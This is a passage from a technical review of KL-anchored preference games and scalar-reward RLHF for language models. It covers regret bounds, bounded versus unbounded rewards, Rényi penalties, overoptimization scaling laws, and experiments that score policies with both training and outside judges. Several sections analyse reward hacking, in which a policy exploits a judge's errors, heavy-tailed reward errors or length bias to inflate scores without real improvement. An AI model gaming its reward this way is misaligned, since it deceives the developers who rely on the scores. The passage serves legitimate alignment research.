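Regret again grows like √T, with no exponential dependence on 1/τ, and the algorithm needs neither an explicit preference model nor a solver for the whole game. The proof assumes that the policy set is finite and includes the reference and the equilibrium. The set must also contain the policy produced by an exact mirror-descent step from each member, except members already very close to the equilibrium. Log density ratios between any two policies must be at most a constant divided by τ.

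The algorithm needs a large number of labels. Round t re-estimates the win rate of every response collected so far against t new samples, which takes about t³ comparisons. T rounds use roughly T⁴/4 comparisons, so a run of 100 rounds needs about 26 million. The average gap shrinks like 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds and about 256 times as many labels. Nan and colleagues say they did not try to optimize the batch size. The version they run on language models replaces the search for an explorer with an approximation that needs less compute, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

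Another way to deal with unfamiliar rivals is to assume that preferences have a simple structure. In the generalized bilinear model that Lee and colleagues study, a known function φ describes each response by d numerical features, and

P*(y ≻ y') = μ(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y')),

where μ is a fixed increasing function such as the logistic function σ. The unknown matrix Θ is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping the two responses flips the sign of the product, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Unlike a scalar reward, this model allows cycles. With two features, three responses whose feature vectors point 120° apart can form a cycle in which each majority is 70%.

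Every comparison provides information about the same matrix, which has d(d − 1)/2 free entries for d features, or 4,950 for 100 features. Comparisons among familiar responses can therefore predict how an unfamiliar one would fare, as long as its features are combinations of those already in the data. The data must cover directions in feature space rather than individual responses. This does not help when people dislike a response for a reason the features leave out.

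Under this model, Lee and colleagues show that an algorithm that plays the equilibrium of its current estimate has regret of order d⁴(log T)²/(τ·C_min), where C_min measures feature coverage and is small when coverage is poor. The average gap therefore shrinks almost as fast as 1/T. The improvement over 1/√T comes from their squared-error bound (see the previous section), which requires a penalty. For problems with many features, they also analyze a method that explores for a fixed period and then commits to one policy. Its regret grows like √T but depends on the rank of Θ instead of d.

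Nan and colleagues obtain regret of order (log T)/τ with a variant of their method, BENPO, which searches for the most uncertain individual responses instead of an explorer policy. They assume a finite set of candidate preference functions that contains the true one. They also compare it with earlier fast rates, from the greedy method of Wu and colleagues and from work by Nayak and colleagues (2025):

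| Online method | What it relies on | Regret over T rounds | Exponential in 1/τ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Estimated preference model, game solver | √T | No |
| ENPO (Nan and colleagues) | Policy set closed under mirror-descent steps | √T | No |
| Greedy sampling (Wu and colleagues) | Estimated preference model, game solver | log T | Yes |
| Bilinear model (Lee and colleagues) | Known features, feature coverage, game solver | (log T)² | Disputed |
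| Nayak and colleagues | Linear preference model, game solver | log T | No |
| BENPO (Nan and colleagues) | Finite set of preference functions, game solver | log T | No |

The entry for the bilinear model is "disputed" because Lee and colleagues state a rate with only a factor of 1/τ, whereas Nan and colleagues list it among the results with an exponential dependence under a KL penalty. The exponential factor may enter through feature coverage. A greedy method learns from its own policy's responses, and a weakly anchored policy can make some responses up to e^(1/τ) times rarer than they are under the reference policy.

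Every method in the table that achieves logarithmic regret has to solve a full game in each round, which is impractical for a large language model. No one yet knows whether an algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret using only ordinary policy optimization.

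## Do the arguments for a KL penalty in scalar-reward RLHF carry over?

Most research on KL penalties concerns RLHF with a scalar reward, and only part of it applies to preference games. Several well-known failures of the penalty depend on the reward being able to grow without limit. These don't occur in preference games, because a win rate can't exceed 1. Other failures require only that the judge rank responses wrongly, and these apply to preference games too.

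### The gain that the penalty has to hold back

In the anchored game, τ times the sum of the two KL divergences between the policy and the reference equals the policy's gain in win rate under P̂. For RLHF, the same derivation gives

β [KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π)] = average reward under π − average reward under π_ref.

The right side is at most 1/2 in the game, but in RLHF it is a gain in learned reward, which has no fixed upper limit. The comparison data constrain the rewards of responses like those in the data, but the reward model can give unfamiliar text a reward far outside that range. Reward gaps also add up. In a chain of eleven responses where each beats the one before it 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry reward rises by about 2.2 at every step, so the last response's reward is about 22 above the first's, although its win rate is still at most 1.

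The penalty strengths β and τ have different units, because β is weighed against reward, where a gap measures log-odds of winning, and τ is weighed against win rate. When two responses are nearly even, the win rate differs from one half by about a quarter of the reward gap, so β acts like a τ of β/4.

Now repeat the earlier calculation for a rare class of overrated responses, whose probability goes from p under the reference policy to q after training. If the judge gives each one a probability a of beating an ordinary response, a Bradley–Terry model expresses that as a reward gap of logit(a), so RLHF gives

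logit q = logit p + logit(a)/β,

where the game has (a − 1/2)/τ as the last term. The table shows how far each method shifts the log-odds of the class.

| Judged chance of winning, a | RLHF, β = 0.05 | Game, τ = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 44 | 50 |
| 99% | 92 | 61 |
| 99.9% | 138 | 62.4 |
| Approaching 100% | no limit | 62.5 |

With these settings, the game shifts the odds more than RLHF does until a reaches about 94%, and less after that. But a shift of 61 is enough to make a response that the reference produces once in 10²⁶ attempts half of the policy's output, so the ceiling makes a practical difference only when τ is much larger. At τ = 0.05, the game's shift never exceeds 10, while RLHF with β = 0.2, which gives about the same shift when a is near 50%, reaches 35 at a = 99.9%.

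### Near-certain preferences

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, traced the unlimited shift to the log-odds. They studied objectives of the form

E[Ψ(P*(y ≻ y'))] − τ KL(π‖π_ref),

where y comes from the policy, y' comes from a fixed policy μ, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and Ψ is the log-odds, this objective has the same solution as RLHF. Raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% then earns as much as raising it from 50% to 91%.

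If people always prefer y to y', the Bradley–Terry reward gap is infinite, and the optimal policy never produces y', however strong the KL penalty. People rarely agree so completely, but unanimous results are common in small samples. When 80% of people prefer y, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time. If only one annotator has compared a pair, the observed win rate is always 0 or 1.

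The problem is most serious for direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method that skips the reward model and fits the policy directly to the recorded choices. Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF is more robust because its reward models underfit. Developers regularize these models, which keeps their rewards finite even when every recorded choice goes the same way, but DPO lacks this protection. In one small test with three responses and one comparison per pair, DPO put all its probability on the overall winner at every penalty strength. DPO also drives the probability of any response with no recorded wins to zero, and such responses are common when data are sparse. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also argues that DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can dominate the KL term.

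The remedy that Azar and colleagues proposed, identity preference optimization (IPO), sets Ψ(P) = P, so the policy maximizes its win rate against μ. The solution, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes it, is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P*(y ≻ μ)/τ).

The analysis of the game starts with this same formula, as the best response to a fixed opponent. If μ is instead the policy being trained, the formula becomes the game's equilibrium condition. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) accordingly describes the online version of IPO as equivalent to Nash-MD.

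Suppose y₁ always beats y₂, and μ and the reference policy each choose either one with probability 1/2. Then y₁ wins against μ 3/4 of the time and y₂ wins 1/4 of the time, so IPO produces y₁ with probability σ(1/(2τ)). That is 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1, whereas DPO produces y₁ every time at any τ. The anchored game gives the same probabilities as IPO in this example.

IPO learns from a fixed dataset by least squares, pushing the winner's log density ratio to exceed the loser's by 1/(2τ) for each recorded choice. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this target is the same for every pair, which amplifies the training signal on close preferences and dampens it on clear ones. Conflicting labels correct for this to some extent. If 60% of the labels on a pair favor y, the best fit is a difference of 0.1/τ, which is what a win-rate gap of 10 points should produce. With one label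 per pair, the correction depends on the network treating similar pairs alike.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises a more serious objection, that the loss controls the ratio of two responses' probabilities but not how close either probability stays to its reference value. Azar and colleagues give an example in their appendix. The reference produces three responses equally often, but the data compare only y₁ and y₂. Every policy with the right ratio of y₁ to y₂ minimizes the loss, including one that answers y₃ 99% of the time. Their uniqueness theorem therefore requires the data to include every response the reference can produce. INPO, the self-play method described earlier, uses a loss of the same form but draws its pairs from the current policy, so y₃ enters the data once the policy starts producing it.

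### A few enormous errors

The penalty fails when a near-certain preference makes one reward gap infinite. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that it can also fail with finite rewards if very large errors are not rare enough. They write the learned reward as true value plus error, and call the error heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

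Suppose the chance that a reference response has an error above t is e^(−√t). Take a policy that behaves like the reference except that, once in 100,000 responses, it produces one with an error above a million. Its average learned reward rises by at least 10. Such responses have probability e^(−1000) under the reference, so the KL divergence is about

10⁻⁵ × (1000 − 11.5) ≈ 0.01 nats.

More extreme responses achieve the same gain with even less KL divergence. If the policy produces errors above ten billion once in a billion responses, the same gain requires only 0.0001 nats. The policy's true value hardly changes, because nearly all of its responses are the same as before. No β can prevent this, because the normalizing constant in the RLHF formula is infinite and the penalized objective therefore has no maximum. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, a gain of 10 would require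 about 10 nats however extreme the responses were.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy within the budget exceeds the target. They also proved that if the reward's error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is light-tailed but unbounded, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. They doubt that errors are independent in practice.

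Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Rewards on random token sequences and on text from a chat model looked mostly light-tailed, although the 7-billion-parameter model's rewards on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-reward token strings found none worth exploiting, since producing the best one 1% of the time would take 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. So the effect is a concern for future reward models, but the tests did not show it in these two. Kwa and colleagues also concluded that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked with imperfect rewards.

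They note that a bounded reward prevents the effect, and a win rate is bounded. The policy that changes one response in 100,000 can raise its win rate by at most 0.001 percentage points. More generally, the gain in win rate can't exceed the fraction of probability that the policy has moved to other responses. To gain 20 points under the judge, it must change at least a fifth of its output, so a large exploit can't depend on only a handful of extreme responses. Developers who read samples have a fair chance of seeing it.

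This protection is narrow, however. Pinsker's inequality limits the gain over the reference to √(KL/2), which reaches 50 points at half a nat. The gain can never exceed 50 points anyway, so the inequality adds no limit beyond that KL. The protection also depends on the payoff being a win rate. As noted earlier, a game played for log-odds splits into two ordinary RLHF problems with unbounded rewards.

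### Rényi penalties

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, keep the unbounded reward and change the penalty. They use the Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

D_α(π‖π_ref) = log E[(π(y)/π_ref(y))^(α−1)] / (α − 1), with y drawn from π.

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. At α = 2 it is the logarithm of the coverage, so it is closely related to the chi-squared penalty discussed earlier. A Rényi divergence averages a power of the density ratio before taking the logarithm, so it heavily penalizes a huge ratio even on a rare response. In the example above, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats has an order-2 Rényi divergence of about 977 nats.

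Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that if the chance of a reward error above t falls roughly like e^(−t^θ), a fixed Rényi budget D limits the gain in learned reward to the order of D^(1/θ). This bound holds even when θ is below 1, which makes the rewards heavy-tailed. Under a Rényi budget, the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by a power of the amount by which its reward exceeds a threshold, and responses below the threshold get probability zero. Under KL, the multiplier is an exponential of the reward.

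They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model and measured quality with a stronger one. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each learned reward to the power 6, 8 or 10, which preserves the ranking of responses. With a KL penalty, measured quality rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it rose and leveled off. They saw the same contrast in a separate experiment, where they trained a policy to find nonsense strings that a reward model scores highly.

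These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the penalty's form, because the Rényi runs also had a stronger penalty. Every run used a weight of 1, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence. The theorem limits how much the learned reward can grow but doesn't show that the remaining growth reflects real improvement. A preference game already has that limit because win rates are bounded. A Rényi penalty would add control of coverage to the game, which would tighten the bound on false gains.

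### Bounded but backwards

Training against a judge can make a policy worse even when the judge's scores aren't extreme. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) studies scalar rewards that rank the best responses in reverse order. The policy's true win rate can look acceptable while its KL divergence from the reference policy is small, but the win rate collapses as the divergence grows.

The anchored game behaves the same way, and one case has an exact solution. In this case, the reference policy's responses are ranked by true quality from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and people always prefer the higher-quality response. The judge orders the lower half correctly and places it below the upper half, but it reverses the order within the upper half, so it ranks a response of middling quality highest and the truly best response in the middle.

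Let G(s) be the share of the policy's output that the judge ranks below s. This is also the win rate, under the judge, of a response with rank s. The equilibrium condition then becomes a differential equation, G'(s) ∝ e^(G(s)/τ), with the solution

G(s) = −τ log(1 − s(1 − e^(−1/τ))).

From this we can calculate the policy's win rate against the reference:

| τ | KL from reference (nats) | Win rate under P̂ | Win rate under P* |
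|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 58% | 55% |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 69% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 90% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 7.0 | 95% | 52% |
| 0.008 | 58 | 99% | 50% |

The true win rate peaks at about 58% and then falls back to the reference's level, while the judged win rate keeps rising. This happens because the policy becomes concentrated where the judge's ranking is wrong, even though no response here is especially rare or has an extreme score.

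### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first measured this rise and fall carefully, in scalar-reward RLHF, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized GPT-3-series policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

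Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

d · (c₁ − c₂ log d),

with constants c₁ and c₂ fitted to the runs. It rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score continues to climb. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

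Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most runs. When they added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the gold score settle earlier, much as stopping the run early would, and it raised the proxy score at a given KL without raising the gold score. They warned that this finding could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

A short calculation explains why early stopping and a penalty can be interchangeable in RLHF. Mirror descent without a penalty multiplies each response's probability by e^(ηr(y)) at every step. After T steps from the reference, the policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(ηT·r(y)), which is exactly the RLHF solution with β = 1/(ηT). In the game, T steps of self-play without a penalty give

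π_ref(y) · exp(ηT · P̂(y ≻ π̄)),

up to a constant, where π̄ is the average of the policies so far. This is a best response to *past* opponents with penalty strength 1/(ηT). The anchored equilibrium is a best response to itself. The two can differ considerably when preferences contain a cycle, because self-play without a penalty may circle instead of settling. So the game gives developers a reason to use a penalty that RLHF doesn't, namely that it helps training converge. That has no bearing on whether the judge is right.

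Later work supports the curve more strongly than it supports the finding about the penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train no separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of gold scores. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimization as persisting across RLHF, DPO and methods that choose among several sampled responses.

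*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the path of training matters as well as its target. Weakening the KL penalty in stages worked better than keeping it fixed, but worse than periodically replacing the reference with the current policy. The two staged procedures have the same optimal policy at each stage if every earlier stage has converged. The proposed explanation for the difference is that a fresh reference keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has proved accurate. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the penalty only determines when training stops.

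Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how large a KL budget a given amount of comparison data can support. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation s, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. The reference chooses without regard to reward. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, no policy can improve the average true reward by more than

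s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K in this formula reflects how far any policy within the budget can raise the average of a normal variable. The other term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and they provide no useful information about other responses. The largest of N normal draws exceeds the mean by about s√(2 log N).

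Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. This form implies that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their largest dataset has 300,000 comparisons, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. If each comparison informs only its own prompt, the dataset supports a KL budget of log 601, or about 6.4 nats.

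The upper bound covers any policy trained on the comparisons, so it also applies to preference games whenever true preferences follow a scalar reward. At τ = 0.008 the divergence in the game can reach 62.5 nats, but under this model a policy would need about 10²⁷ comparisons per prompt to use that much. The model treats responses as unrelated, whereas real judges generalize from one response to similar ones, so the 6.4 nats are an illustration rather than a recommended setting.

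### When users disagree

The game's clearest theoretical advantage over RLHF appears when users want different things, and is unrelated to errors in the judge. Gölz and colleagues measure each method by its distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any policy within the KL budget could achieve to the average utility the method achieves.

Their guarantee for the game, described earlier, amounts to a distortion of at most about b/2 when b, the sharpness of users' choices, is large. The exponential loss they prove for RLHF comes from a case with three kinds of response and two groups of users. With b = 10, the utilities are:

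| | Share of users | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 0.045% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 99.955% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | | 0.1 | 0.00045 | 0.9995 |

The comparison data consist almost entirely of responses of kind C, so nearly every comparison that involves A or B is against C. The majority almost never chooses A or B over C, but the minority nearly always chooses B over C and has no preference between A and C. As a result, B beats C 0.050% of the time and A beats C 0.035% of the time.

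Halpern and colleagues explain that a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their average win rate in the data. It therefore gives B a higher reward than A, even though A would beat B in 73% of direct comparisons. Those comparisons are too rare in the data to affect the fit.

The reference policy reverses these proportions, producing A and B about half the time each and C almost never. A KL budget of log 2, or 0.69 nats, is enough to move all the probability to A or all of it to B, but not to make C common. RLHF moves the probability to B and gets an average utility of 0.00045, about 220 times less than the 0.1 that A would have given. The game, which compares A and B directly, moves the probability to A.

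At b = 20, RLHF loses a factor of 2.4 million on the same construction, while the game is guaranteed to lose at most a factor of 10. But at these values of b, users almost never choose against their own preferences. At b = 4.6, where users pick the worst response over the best 1% of the time, RLHF loses a factor of only 2.2. The game's guarantee there is 2.3, so this example no longer shows a difference between RLHF and the game.

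When the comparisons come from the reference policy instead, RLHF's worst known distortion is a factor of about b, twice the game's bound. If the two responses in each pair are correlated, RLHF's distortion is unbounded even for fixed b, while the game's guarantee still holds.

No method could do much better than the game. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority cares intensely about one response and the majority slightly prefers all the others, with group sizes chosen so that either response in any pair is equally likely to win. If each user supplies one comparison, the data can't identify the response the minority cares about, so any method loses a factor of about b/2 in the worst case.

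These results assume unlimited comparisons, so the game's judge matches the population's win rates exactly. RLHF goes wrong here because one scalar reward has to summarize users who disagree. If the judge in the example wrongly favored B over A, the game would also choose B and lose the same factor of 220.

### The two methods side by side

| | Scalar-reward RLHF | Anchored preference game |
|---|---|---|
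| Penalty strength × two-way KL equals | Gain in learned reward, possibly unbounded | Gain in judged win rate, at most 1/2 |
| Log-odds shift for a response judged certain to win | Unlimited | 1/(2τ) |
| Huge learned gain at tiny KL | Possible with heavy-tailed rewards | Impossible |
| Judge ranks the best responses backwards | True quality can rise, then fall | True win rate can rise, then fall |
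| Penalty compared with early stopping | Same policy in the tabular case | Different when the opponent's changes matter |
| Worst-case loss of average utility at equal KL, with accurate win rates | At least exponential in b | About b/2 |

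## What do experiments show about the penalty and the judge's errors?

The most direct way to measure exploitation is to score the same policies twice, once with the judge that trained them and once with people. The closest experiment is a summarization study by Munos and colleagues, who used a much larger language model in place of people. At τ = 0.008, the trained policies gained a good deal of win rate under the training judge that they didn't gain under the larger model.

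### One set of policies, two judges

Munos and colleagues trained their judges on 92,820 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The judges were preference models with 110 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Larger models agreed with human raters more often, but going from 3 to 11 billion added little, so they used the 3-billion-parameter model. On test pairs where the raters had been confident, its accuracy peaked at about 78%, compared with 76% for a scalar reward model of the same size. An error rate of about 22% on fairly clear-cut pairs is far too high for the earlier bounds on false gains to be informative at τ = 0.008.

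They then fine-tuned a smaller summarization model for 10,000 steps with each method, using its supervised version as both the starting point and the reference policy. For the preference game, they tried τ = 0.005, 0.008, 0.01 and 0.02 and chose 0.008. For an RLHF baseline, they tried values of β from 0.01 to 0.2 and chose 0.05, which acts like a τ of about 0.0125 when two responses are almost equally preferred. The policies trained on the game differed mainly in w, the reference policy's weight in the opponent's mixture.

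The researchers compared every pair of policies 1,000 times using the training judge and 2,000 times using PaLM 2 Large. They prompted PaLM 2 to pick the better summary and did not train it further. Sampling error is at most about 3 percentage points for the training judge and 2 for PaLM 2.

Against the supervised model, the two judges agree almost perfectly. Self-play (w = 0) wins 98.1% of comparisons under the training judge and 98.3% under PaLM 2, and the policy with w = 0.125 wins 98.6% and 98.2%. The false gain against the reference is therefore about zero. But a weak opponent makes this an easy test, and win rates of 98% leave little room for the judges to disagree. The RLHF baseline is a stronger opponent:

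| Weight w on the reference | Win rate against RLHF, training judge | Win rate against RLHF, PaLM 2 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 74% | 49% | 25 |
| 0.125 | 77% | 60% | 17 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 52% | 23 |
| 0.375 | 74% | 56% | 18 |
| 0.5 | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| 0.625 | 45% | 44% | 1 |
| 0.75 | 34% | 28% | 6 |
| 1 (best response to the reference) | 17% | 15% | 2 |

The training judge prefers self-play to RLHF three times out of four, while PaLM 2 rates them about even. This difference is consistent with exploitation of the training judge, but other explanations are possible.

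The RLHF baseline learned from a different model, so policies trained on the preference model may have an advantage when that same model compares them with the baseline. Leaving out the baseline tests this. Self-play and the policy with w = 0.625 used the same judge, τ and number of steps. The training judge prefers self-play to that policy 76% of the time, but PaLM 2 does so only 55% of the time. Both judges clearly prefer the policy with w = 0.625 to the one with w = 1, by 83% and 79%. They agree about the improvement from the weakest policy to a middling one, but largely disagree about the further improvement to self-play. Overoptimization in scalar-reward RLHF has a similar pattern, in which the early gains are mostly real but the later ones mostly aren't.

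Another possible explanation is the KL penalty itself. Munos and colleagues label the first set of results as penalized payoffs, so part of the gap could come from differences in KL divergence. The numbers don't fit that label, however. The best possible penalized payoff against the reference is

τ log E[exp(P̂(y ≻ π_ref)/τ)], with y drawn from π_ref.

This is the τ log Z from the best-response calculation. It is largest when the judge ranks all responses in a strict order and is certain about every pair, because the win rates of reference responses are then spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that case it equals about 1 + τ log τ, which is 96.1% at τ = 0.008. Most of the reported scores against the reference are above this, so they are almost certainly plain win rates.

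The most serious objection is that PaLM 2 may not judge summaries as people do. The training judge was trained on human ratings of this task, while PaLM 2 was only given a prompt. If raters care about something that PaLM 2 doesn't take into account, part of the gain that looks false is real. PaLM 2 prefers the policy with w = 0.125 to self-play slightly more often than the training judge does (59% against 55%), so it isn't simply worse at telling good summaries apart. Only human ratings of the same pairs could show which judge is right.

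The policy with w = 0.125 did best under both judges, which suggests that some training against the reference helps. The best value of w is less certain, because PaLM 2's win rates vary between neighboring values of w by more than sampling error, so results may differ considerably between training runs. Munos and colleagues also used the same settings for all the game-based methods. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* tuned each method separately on a summarization task, and Munos and colleagues suggest this could explain why some of the comparisons came out differently. That paper also combines the mixed opponent with IPO's squared loss, in a method called IPO-MD. Unlike Nash-MD, which adjusts the probability of only one response in a pair, IPO-MD adjusts both, which may make training less noisy.

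### The policy trained only to beat the reference

The policy with w = 1 beats the supervised model 93% of the time under the training judge and 94% under PaLM 2, but it loses to every other trained policy under both judges. Munos and colleagues suspect "preference hacking", in which the policy overfits to one opponent and so adapts too closely to the preference model.

The reported win rates offer little support for this. A policy that exploited the training judge should score higher under that judge than under PaLM 2, but its win rate against self-play is 8% under the training judge and 21% under PaLM 2. It also has the lowest win rate of all the trained policies against the supervised model, about 5 points below self-play's.

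This is odd, because the policy was trained to maximize its win rate against the supervised model minus 0.008 per nat of KL divergence. A 5-point shortfall in win rate would be worthwhile only if the policy were about 6 nats closer to the reference than the self-play policy is. Otherwise, the self-play policy did better on this objective than the policy trained for it, which would mean that training fell short. That could easily happen against a weak opponent, because once a policy wins more than 90% of its comparisons, nearly every response gets a score close to 1 and there is little left to learn from. In self-play the opponent improves too, so the scores stay informative. Munos and colleagues don't report KL divergences, which would distinguish between these two explanations.

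### Replacing the KL penalty

In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested whether other penalties work better than KL. They started from SPPO, a self-play method with no penalty for leaving the reference, and added a penalty term to its loss. The judge was PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. In their main experiments, they trained Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, for three iterations on about 60,000 prompts, with five sampled responses per prompt.

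The experiments compared the usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), with the chi-squared divergence and the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π). Forward KL is large when the new policy stops giving responses that the reference often gives. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, an automated benchmark that estimates how often a model's answers beat those of GPT-4 Turbo. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the benchmark's bias toward long answers. The experiments also measured Self-BLEU, the overlap among 16 answers to the same prompt, so lower values mean more variety.

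| Penalty | Length-controlled win rate | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 28.5% | 0.758 |
| Chi-squared | 30.0% | 0.739 |
| KL | 34.2% | 0.691 |
| KL and forward KL | 35.4% | 0.714 |

The best combination also raised the uncorrected win rate from 31.0% to 38.3%, with answers about 6% longer. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, KL alone raised the length-controlled win rate from 38.8% to 43.7%, although answers became 21% longer. Forward KL alone made that model slightly worse than no penalty. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, KL raised the rate by only 1.3 points.

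Tang and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps by limiting the damage from PairRM's mistakes. To see what happens without the penalty, they ran SPPO for nine iterations. The length-controlled win rate peaked at 29.2% in the third iteration and fell to 22.9% by the eighth, while the average answer grew from 1,802 characters in the first to 3,402 in the ninth. A judge that overrates long answers would produce this pattern. The results for these iterations don't include win rates as judged by PairRM, so it's unclear whether PairRM's scores kept rising as quality fell.

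Another of their results suggests a different explanation. On held-out prompts, PairRM, the training judge, preferred the policy with both KL penalties to SPPO's third iteration 57% of the time. If the penalty had mainly restrained exploitation, the penalized policy should have done worse under PairRM and better under other judges. No policy beats an unanchored equilibrium under P̂, so SPPO had not reached its target equilibrium, and at least part of the penalty's benefit came from making training work better.

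A third evaluator, the reward model ArmoRM, gave the two policies nearly equal overall scores, 0.719 for the penalized policy and 0.716 for SPPO, and scored SPPO slightly higher on honesty. The large gain on AlpacaEval may therefore depend partly on what AlpacaEval rewards.

Huang and colleagues proved that the chi-squared penalty controls false gains much better than KL does, but the experiment in which chi-squared gave a weak result isn't a close test of their theory. Tang and colleagues clipped the gradient of the chi-squared penalty at 10 to keep training stable. This weakens the penalty most on responses with very large density ratios, which it must suppress for the theory to hold. They also gave chi-squared a weight of 0.1 and KL a weight of 0.5, so the penalties differed in strength as well as in form.

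Tang and colleagues add the KL penalty to a squared loss whose scale depends on the step size η, so the penalty's weight isn't τ itself. The equivalent τ is proportional to the weight divided by η. Stronger penalties led to longer answers, although simple anchoring should pull the average length back toward the original model's 1,676 characters. Three iterations of training may be too few for the policy to behave like the equilibrium.

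Experiments show that a penalty can correct a judge's error in a toy game where the true equilibrium is known. Each player chooses a single number. Self-play with a well-chosen penalty ends near the true equilibrium, while self-play without one moves toward the judge's mistaken equilibrium. But the game was designed with the true equilibrium between the reference and the mistaken equilibrium, so some amount of pull toward the reference was bound to help.

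### Anchoring by sampling

Best-of-Nash, a method from Hosseini and colleagues, computes an equilibrium among N reference responses without changing the model's parameters. A variant called Nash Mirror Descent approximates the equilibrium through repeated small updates, which is faster when N is large. Its "regularization parameter" β penalizes distance from the previous update, not from the reference, so it sets the step size. Hosseini and colleagues found that changing β made almost no difference, as expected if every step size leads to roughly the same equilibrium. This finding is not evidence about how sensitive results are to τ.

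In these methods, sampling anchors the policy to the reference. A response y can be chosen only if it is among the N samples, which happens with probability at most N·π_ref(y), so no density ratio can exceed N. With N = 64, this is the same cap that the KL penalty gives at τ = 1/log 64, or about 0.24, which is a much tighter anchor than τ = 0.008. The KL divergence can't exceed log 64, or 4.2 nats, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz bound the false gain against the reference is at most 8ε, where ε is the judge's error on reference pairs.

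Hosseini and colleagues tested the methods on 100 prompts from each of three datasets, with an 8-billion-parameter model as the reference and another as the judge. An outside judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared the chosen responses with reference answers from the datasets. It compared each pair in both orders, and if the two verdicts conflicted, the pair counted as a draw, worth half a win.

| Dataset | Reference policy | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Highest average win rate |
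|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (general help) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% | 45.7% |

On the summaries, the win rate measured by the outside judge rose steadily as N increased from 1 to 64, with no sign of the decline that overoptimization would cause. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter training judge with PairRM, which is 20 times smaller, gave similar results. Both findings make sense if the judges are reasonably accurate on typical reference responses and the method can't move far from those responses. Neither finding shows what would happen with a weaker anchor.

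The last column of the table shows the results of a simpler rule, which picks the response with the highest average win rate against the other samples, without computing the equilibrium. It does nearly as well, and with 100 prompts the differences could easily be due to chance. Hosseini and colleagues found that in 74% of sampled sets, this response beats every other one in the set, so the equilibrium always chooses it too. Cycles at the top therefore seem to be fairly uncommon among typical answers to a prompt, at least under this judge.

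A separate test compared a reward model and a preference model trained from the same 4-billion-parameter base on the same data. With 128 samples per prompt, picking the response with the highest reward won 64% of comparisons and Best-of-Nash won 68%. The difference favors the preference model but is again small for a test of this size.

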